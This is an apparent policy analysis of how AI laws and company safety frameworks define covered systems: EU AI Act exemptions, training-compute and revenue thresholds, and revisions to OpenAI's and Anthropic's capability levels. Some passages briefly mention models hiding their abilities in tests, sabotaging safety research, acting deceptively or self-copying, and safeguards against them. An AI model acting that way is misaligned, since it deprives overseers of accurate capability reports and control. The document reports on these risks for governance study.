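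Self-classification is riskier when providers keep no record of it. Under the AI Act, a provider that exempts its own system must write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the assessment. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 80*, if they conclude that the system is high-risk, they can order the provider to comply. They can fine a provider that ignores the order, or one that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

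In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration of exempted systems as part of a simplification package. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* recounts that the EU's data protection bodies objected, and that the member states and the European Parliament kept the requirement. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the amended *Annex VIII* drops two of the items providers had to enter.

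| Information about an exempted system | Act as passed in 2024 | Commission's 2025 proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment, which authorities can demand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry in the EU database | Yes | No | Yes |
| Condition that the provider relies on | In the entry | No entry | In the entry |
| Short summary of the provider's reasons | In the entry | No entry | Removed |
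| EU countries where the system is available | In the entry | No entry | Removed |

The amendments also postponed the high-risk requirements for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay affects which systems the rules cover, because a system already on the market by the starting date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Hiring tools launched during the extra 16 months can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

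Another change narrowed a separate rule, which classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of a regulated product. Software used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component. However, EU lawmakers specified that software still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety. Paul Weiss reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a maker can't avoid this classification by calling a component a "performance optimiser" if a realistic fault in it could injure someone.

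### Do the exemptions only spare trivial tools?

Defenders of such exemptions say they mostly free tools that don't need regulation. Without Article 6(3), a program that finds duplicate job applications would face much the same requirements as one that decides whom to reject. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems even with the exemption, and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real" and merely buy time.

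This is a strong argument for having an exemption. The EU's list of sensitive areas is wide, and most software in a personnel department makes no decisions about anyone. New York's narrower definition has the same justification, since few people would want an independent audit of a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by surname. It is a weaker argument for letting companies exempt themselves without any public record. A short public entry for each exempted tool would take little effort and would show whether the tool is trivial, so inspectors would know where to look.

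The EU's arrangement is better than New York's on this point, although it is still untested. A European inspector will be able to draw a sample from a list of exempted systems, while New York's auditors had to start from companies that might or might not have been using AI. Removing the summary of reasons seems a mistake, because the provider must write the full assessment anyway and would save perhaps an hour. Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants will see that a provider calls its tool "preparatory", but they have no right to demand the assessment and will have to persuade an authority to ask why.

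## Computing-power and revenue thresholds in AI law

Laws on the most powerful AI models classify the models by training compute, and some also classify developers by revenue. How much a person still decides matters little. Because both measures are numbers, a developer has less room to avoid the law through interpretation than a maker of hiring software does. Some room remains, because someone has to decide which operations count toward a model's total and which company they belong to.

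### The European Union's two thresholds

The AI Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. Developers can't measure this directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a written prompt. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

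For many language models, developers can estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The Commission did this calculation for several unnamed models. One had 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold. Another had 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just above it.

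The compute threshold alone doesn't decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model qualifies even below the threshold. The Commission also changed the threshold after a public consultation. Several of its reference models fell below 10^23 FLOP, but officials decided that these didn't represent the models the Act should cover, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

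According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the upper tier's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. If officials reject the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

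The upper-tier threshold uses "cumulative" compute, which generally means providers must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The count for the 10^23 threshold is narrower and includes only operations that directly update the model's parameters. The guidelines give examples of what does and does not count as cumulative compute.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
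| Operations that directly update the model's parameters | Tests that only diagnose the model |
| Generating private synthetic data (training text that a model writes), including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs this one learns from, a method called distillation |
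| | Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something |

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. One industry objection is that private synthetic data should be left out too, since only part of a generated dataset may end up in the final training mix and developers can't isolate the computation behind that part. The Commission still counts private synthetic data, but it tolerates estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 0.8 × 10^25 in good faith may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

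### When another firm changes the model

Many firms adapt models that someone else built, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. The Commission did not want every such firm to take on a model developer's duties, so its guidelines treat a firm as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That firm has to document only its own changes, unless the original model is in the upper tier. In that case, it takes on all the upper-tier duties, including notifying the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

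Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third test applies only to firms other than the original developer. If that developer keeps training its model, the result still counts as the same model, however much compute the developer adds.

When the modifying firm can't find out how much compute the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is in the upper tier and a third of 10^23 otherwise, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For very large models, this fallback is far stricter than the ordinary test, because training them took many times more than 10^25 FLOP.

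### One definition in three American states

In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI introduced a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no model on the market had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in state law.

California's SB 53, the first of these laws, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general and adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material modification.

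A company that has used that much computing power on a frontier model is a frontier developer. It must publish a basic report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, and summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk.

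The revenue test adds together the revenue of all companies under common control, so a large firm can't avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that grew from $300 million to $5 billion in a single year would keep the lighter duties until the following January.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million and a clause covering distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the minimum cost and the distillation clause with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Removing the distillation clause narrowed the law, but removing the minimum cost widened it, because cheaper chips would otherwise have let some models above 10^26 FLOP cost less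 than $100 million to train. Illinois used the same definition in SB 315.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | No test | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 (presumption) | No test | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| US executive order | More than 10^26 | No test | October 2023 to January 2025 |
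| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | From the start of 2027 |

EU providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York and Illinois dates. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, so the same definition places greater demands on developers there than in California.

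### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue trains a language model. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^25. The laboratory then distils the large model into a small one, using 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training text with the large model and 0.8 × 10^25 to train the small model on it. An unrelated firm fine-tunes the large model with 1 × 10^25 FLOP. Assume that both companies sell in Europe and America and that the New York and Illinois laws are already in force.

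The large model's total of 9 × 10^25 is nine times the EU's threshold and 10% below the American one, so the laboratory has the EU's heaviest duties and none under the three state laws. Leaving out reinforcement learning would lower the total to 6 × 10^25, which doesn't change either result.

Counting additional computation could change whether the state laws apply. If the laboratory had also spent 2 × 10^25 operations generating private text for the large model's pre-training, the EU's method would clearly include them. SB 53 mentions training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, but not generating data. If a court decided that generating the text was part of the original training run, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the state laws would apply. Otherwise, the laboratory would still be outside them.

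The small model's status in Europe also depends on the text it learned from. If the text was private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the Act presumes that the model is in the upper tier. If the text was publicly available, only 0.8 × 10^25 counts and the model is an ordinary general-purpose one. It is well below the American threshold in both cases. Adding the parent's training compute would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26, making the small model a frontier model even though its more capable parent isn't one. That is a reasonable argument against counting the parent's compute in full, but ignoring it would leave out the training that gave the small model much of its ability.

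In Europe, whether the fine-tuning firm counts as a provider depends on whether it can learn or estimate the laboratory's total compute. If it can, the threshold is a third of 9 × 10^25, or 3 × 10^25, and its 1 × 10^25 doesn't make it a provider. If it can't, the substitute threshold is about 0.33 × 10^25, a third of what it used. It would then have all the upper-tier duties for the same work on the same model. This could happen often. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, observed that of the companies making reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

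In California, the fine-tuned model's total is (6 + 3 + 1) × 10^25, or exactly 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26, so this model does not qualify. If the firm had used even one more operation, the result would have been a frontier model, but probably one without a frontier developer. The law requires the developer itself to have used enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company would have. If the laboratory had done the same extra training, it would have become a frontier developer and, with its revenue, a large one.

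| Model in the example | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, 9 × 10^25 | Upper tier | Not covered |
| Large model, if 2 × 10^25 of text generation also counts | Upper tier | Covered, at 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Small model, private training text | Upper tier | Not covered |
| Small model, public training text | Ordinary general-purpose model | Not covered |
| Fine-tuned model, original total known | No provider duties for the firm | Not covered, at exactly 10^26 |
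| Fine-tuned model, original total unknown | Full upper-tier duties for the firm | Not covered, at exactly 10^26 |

California's gap makes sense because the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Without the developer test, a start-up could take on a frontier developer's duties by making small changes to someone else's model. The EU's one-third rule has the same aim, but its fallback can cover firms the rule is meant to spare.

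### Why compute predicts less than it did

Compute thresholds have an empirical basis. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token. Pre-training directly improves this skill, and for years most gains in ability came from scaling up pre-training.

Later stages of training have weakened the link between computing power and capability. GPT-5, for example, outperformed the costlier GPT-4.5. Erben and colleagues note that compute can still predict a model's average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. This is a serious limitation for a safety law, because the danger may come from one skill, such as finding flaws in software.

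A model can also improve after training has ended. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and they often do better when they work longer. If the laboratory in the example let its model work a hundred times longer on each question, the model might solve much harder problems, but its training compute would still be 9 × 10^25. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites this shift toward longer reasoning and the growth of reinforcement learning as the reasons that pre-training compute, an early basis for frontier AI rules, proved risky to rely on.

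Distillation lets a developer reproduce much of a large model's behaviour in a model that takes far less compute to train. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a model that needs less compute, including pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely. It concludes that models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules.

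The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling as researchers find better data and more efficient designs. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 can therefore be more capable than one trained with 2 × 10^25 in 2023, but only the older model exceeds the EU's threshold.

Training compute is still useful, but it is now a better indicator of which developers are competing at the frontier than of how dangerous a particular model is. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, so the biggest training runs still usually produce models near the frontier. According to Erben and colleagues, training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer whose largest run uses 10^25 floating-point operations would reach 10^26 in about a year and a half.

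### Keeping compute as a first filter

Erben and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they would have officials review it twice a year. Bommasani and colleagues favour a first filter that would work in much the same way.

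Raising the threshold would also take the large model in the worked example out of the upper tier, unless the Commission designated it individually. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, since models now need less compute to reach the same ability, but that regulators' limited staff and society's growing defences are reasons to raise it.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had also called for a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although tens of models were about to exceed the existing threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming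 test*. Until the Commission decides, providers must plan training runs without knowing which tier they will fall into, and officials may have to spread their attention over many unremarkable models.

Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This would save officials from repeated arguments over the number, but it would make one company's duties depend on another company's spending. If the largest run were 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and the laboratory's 9 × 10^25 model would be covered. If a rival then trained a model with 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the laboratory's model would no longer be covered, even though it was no safer.

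Any compute rule also needs rules for counting compute. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of cumulative compute encourages developers to choose training methods that technically comply but defeat the rule's purpose. To make false reports harder, they propose having developers estimate compute both from the chips they used and from the model's size and training data, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

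### Defining the category by company size

Revenue is easier to check than computing power because accountants already audit it. A revenue test also matches a company's duties to its resources, which is why California used one for its heavier requirements.

Bommasani and colleagues caution against relying on ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were themselves small by head count in 2025. A size test can also cover a large retailer or bank that is only experimenting with AI.

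SB 53 avoids the retailer problem by applying its compute test first, but it only partly solves the small-company problem. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but almost no revenue could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and still owe only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged part of this in the act, noting that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A measure of spending on AI would catch the start-up, but a fixed sum can quickly become outdated as computing gets cheaper, as New York's abandoned $100 million floor and the same figure in California's vetoed SB 1047 show.

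### Measuring capability directly

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in August 2026 for a definition that changes with the technology. It sees no strong technical basis for the current thresholds and cites Epoch AI's projections of how many models will soon exceed them. It argues that developers of harmless models would then bear the expense of audits and paperwork. The think tank proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks these laws address. The testing body would consult industry and update the definition regularly.

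Brundage and colleagues, who propose outside audits of leading AI companies, also define frontier AI by performance. They include general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a similar definition that covers models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Because Brundage and colleagues also include whole systems, a weaker model in a well-designed product could qualify under their definition.

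In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues set out the drawbacks of their own definition. Proxies such as compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why lawmakers prefer them. Their definition covers models within a year of the leader, so the category also changes size with the speed of progress. If the best test score rises from 50 to 80 in a year, the category includes every model above 50. If it rises only from 78 to 80, the category includes only models above 78. Many models would leave the category because the leader's progress had slowed, even though their own capabilities had not changed.

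A general threshold can also miss a specialized model, such as one trained mainly on biological data that might be dangerous in that field and poor at everything else. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. To limit errors, they also consider letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions, which would require knowledgeable staff. A broad category may also weaken audits, because a sudden rise in demand may encourage auditors to produce many shallow reports.

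Capability tests also come too late to govern the training itself, and the developer may have designed or chosen them.

The harder disagreement is about what the category is for. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want to identify the first models to reach a new level, to learn what is coming, or to cover every model at that level. A moving definition suits the first aim. But if a law is meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks, a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after ten better models appear. Under a moving definition, it might leave the category only because its rivals had improved.

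The Center for Data Innovation proposes defining the category by dangerous capabilities while keeping it limited to relatively few models. These goals are compatible while few models have such capabilities, but they conflict once many do. Erben and colleagues note that society may build defences in the meantime. An older model would then deserve less scrutiny, but a regulator should have to show that those defences exist before exempting the model from oversight.

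It would be reasonable to use compute to warn developers early, and tests of particular dangerous capabilities to decide which models keep the heavier duties. Compute alone is easier to defend where the duties are light, because a transparency law that covers a harmless model only requires its developer to write a report, whereas an audit or licensing law can delay the model's release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

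### The proposals before Congress

The main federal proposal that borrows the states' approach is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft. Its definition matches California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The large model in the worked example, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore also fall outside the federal category, and the same uncertainty about synthetic data would apply.

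Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the state laws, a developer just below the threshold avoids reports, frameworks and, in Illinois, audits. Under these proposals, it could avoid the one check that can stop a release, so gaps in the definition Congress adopts, such as a frontier model without a frontier developer, would matter far more.

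## Capability levels that AI companies define for themselves

The laws in California, New York and Illinois use compute and revenue to determine which developers they cover. Each large developer decides in its own safety policy which abilities make a model dangerous, and it can rewrite that policy later. The first such policies came before the state laws, which now give these policies some legal force.

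### From a named danger to a safeguard

A company safety policy usually names a danger, such as cyberattacks, and describes a capability level at which a model would seriously increase that danger. The company tests its models against that description. Once a model reaches the level, the policy requires stronger safeguards before release or, at the most serious levels, during development.

OpenAI went through these steps with its model GPT-6 Astra. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

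Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests run by specialists, it also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

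OpenAI writes its own capability levels and classifies its own models against them. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. Carmakers also classify their own systems, but they use levels that an engineers' association wrote.

### Three companies, three sets of levels

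The table compares the levels for cyberattack and for AI that speeds up AI research. It draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Company | Cyberattack | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably protected targets. Critical: see Astra above | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
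| Anthropic | No level | Models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI is progressing at "double the rate", plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, or can fully automate a team of AI researchers |

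OpenAI and Anthropic define their research capability levels differently. An AI assistant as good as a mid-career engineer would reach OpenAI's High level, but it might fall well short of doubling the overall pace of progress, which is what Anthropic measures. The same model could therefore be above the threshold at one company and below it at the other.

Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems (ones pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company's August 2026 assessment of its models did not include cyberattacks among the main dangers. He understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer now has to deal with them in practice.

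### How a promise became enforceable

Until 2026, a company could generally break its own safety policy without breaking a law. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

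Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise about frontier AI, and gives government bodies the means to check what they claim. The American Enterprise Institute credits the state laws with holding developers to safety commitments. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, considers the requirement very low. He says a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law punishes a developer for ignoring its own threshold but lets it raise the threshold if it explains why.

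Companies also use their own definitions of the harm they are trying to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would meet the statute's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and it addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

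OpenAI (2026) also separated its policies, announcing a second one in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. A sensible reason for the split is that a company selling in many places would otherwise have to rewrite its whole policy whenever one legislature adopted a new definition. But the split also makes it less clear which promises California can enforce. If a safeguard appears only in the voluntary policy, OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover it.

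### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. It scored each model from Low to Critical and allowed release only if the model scored Medium or lower after safeguards. A model could therefore have been barred from release solely because it was highly effective at changing people's beliefs.

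The April 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI moved other dangers, including models copying themselves or hiding their abilities in tests, to a new group of "research categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as areas that researchers don't yet understand or can't yet test well.

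OpenAI justified the change by saying that it should track a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, for example by restricting political campaigning with its tools, and by investigating influence operations. This approach makes some sense because propaganda works gradually across many conversations, and a test before release may reveal less about it than watching how people use the product. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

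Etzioni's objection is the stronger one, because OpenAI replaced a check that could stop a release with checks that begin after release for this danger, without arguing that the danger had shrunk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

The 2025 revision also made OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to make it only if overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The clause resembles a compute threshold tied to the largest known training run, since in both cases one company's behaviour changes the requirements that apply to another.

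### Insiders and Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic (2026) publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and the reasons for them, so its redefinitions are easier to trace than most. One of the smallest redefinitions concerned the theft of model parameters. The policy required models above a certain capability level to meet a security standard called ASL-3, mainly to prevent such theft.

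The original standard did not cover "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered, for example, an ordinary employee blackmailed by a foreign government.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out the timing. The new wording may well describe what a company can realistically defend against, because insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop. But Anthropic rewrote the standard just before it had to meet it, when it had the most incentive to find the old wording too demanding.

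### Four versions of a research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research more often.

| Version | What a model or the company had to reach |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full automation of entry-level research work, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, treated together |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities as separate levels, each with its own safeguards |
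| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace compressed into one |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacement of all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or observed or expected progress at double the earlier rate |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the dangers of a misaligned model. Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. The policy now in force has no entry-level threshold.

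This change is defensible. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and version 3 extended this by requiring regular risk reports that cover misalignment. A doubtful classification therefore no longer decided whether anyone wrote the analysis. However, the company also gave up a warning threshold that its models were about to cross, and the new one is much further away. Version 3.4 states that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

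In April 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to specify that "doubling the rate of progress" means AI improving twice as fast overall. Readers had noticed that the phrase could also mean each researcher getting twice as much done. Anthropic judged that the revision did not significantly change the policy.

A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have met the threshold on one reading and been far from it on the other. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more productive researchers must become for overall progress to double. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its usual pace, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the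 pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Anthropic's choice between the readings therefore mattered, but its clarification was reasonable because the original phrase about compressing two years into one already pointed to overall progress.

### Plans in place of promises

The largest change in version 3.0 was to what happens when a model reaches a level. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. The policy now separates what the company plans to do from what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry measures unilaterally. Its "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets what it describes as public goals, not hard commitments.

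Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if careful developers paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company says this has not happened yet.

The change weakens one of the original purposes of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who helped develop the idea in 2023 recalls that the policies were meant to force companies to hurry. A developer that had promised not to train a model above some level without certain protections would have a strong reason to build them in time. A company has less reason to hurry toward a goal it can miss without breaking its word.

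*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It also values the new reports and roadmaps, though these still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

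### A model that wasn't "frontier"

Some disputes have been about whether a policy covers a model at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies its major models. It told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so there would be no separate card. That same week it promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release", which leaves OpenAI to decide which models the promise covers.

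OpenAI later argued that GPT-4.1 raised fewer concerns because it was less capable than o3 and introduced no new way of interacting with AI. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, responded that the model's improvements made a report more important. Both points have some merit. Testing every minor update as if it were a breakthrough would waste testers' time, but GPT-4.1 was clearly better at coding than the general-purpose model that most of OpenAI's customers were using.

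California's SB 53 has since removed some of this freedom by requiring developers above its compute threshold to publish a basic report when they release a model, regardless of what they call the model.

### One condition, read two ways

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about what OpenAI was required to do for a model that clearly fell under its framework. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Before the dispute, OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity.

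OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but was applying the safeguards anyway.

The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous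 and pointed to the system card, where it had set out this reading.

| | High cyber capability is enough | Long-range autonomy is also needed |
|---|---|---|
| High for cybersecurity? | Yes, as a precaution | Yes, as a precaution |
| Long-range autonomy? | Irrelevant | No, according to OpenAI's tests |
| Special safeguards owed? | Yes | No |

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, considered the documents unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. It also said OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on stand-in tests and expert judgement. Its framework lists long-range autonomy as a research category, and OpenAI has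 set no thresholds for those categories.

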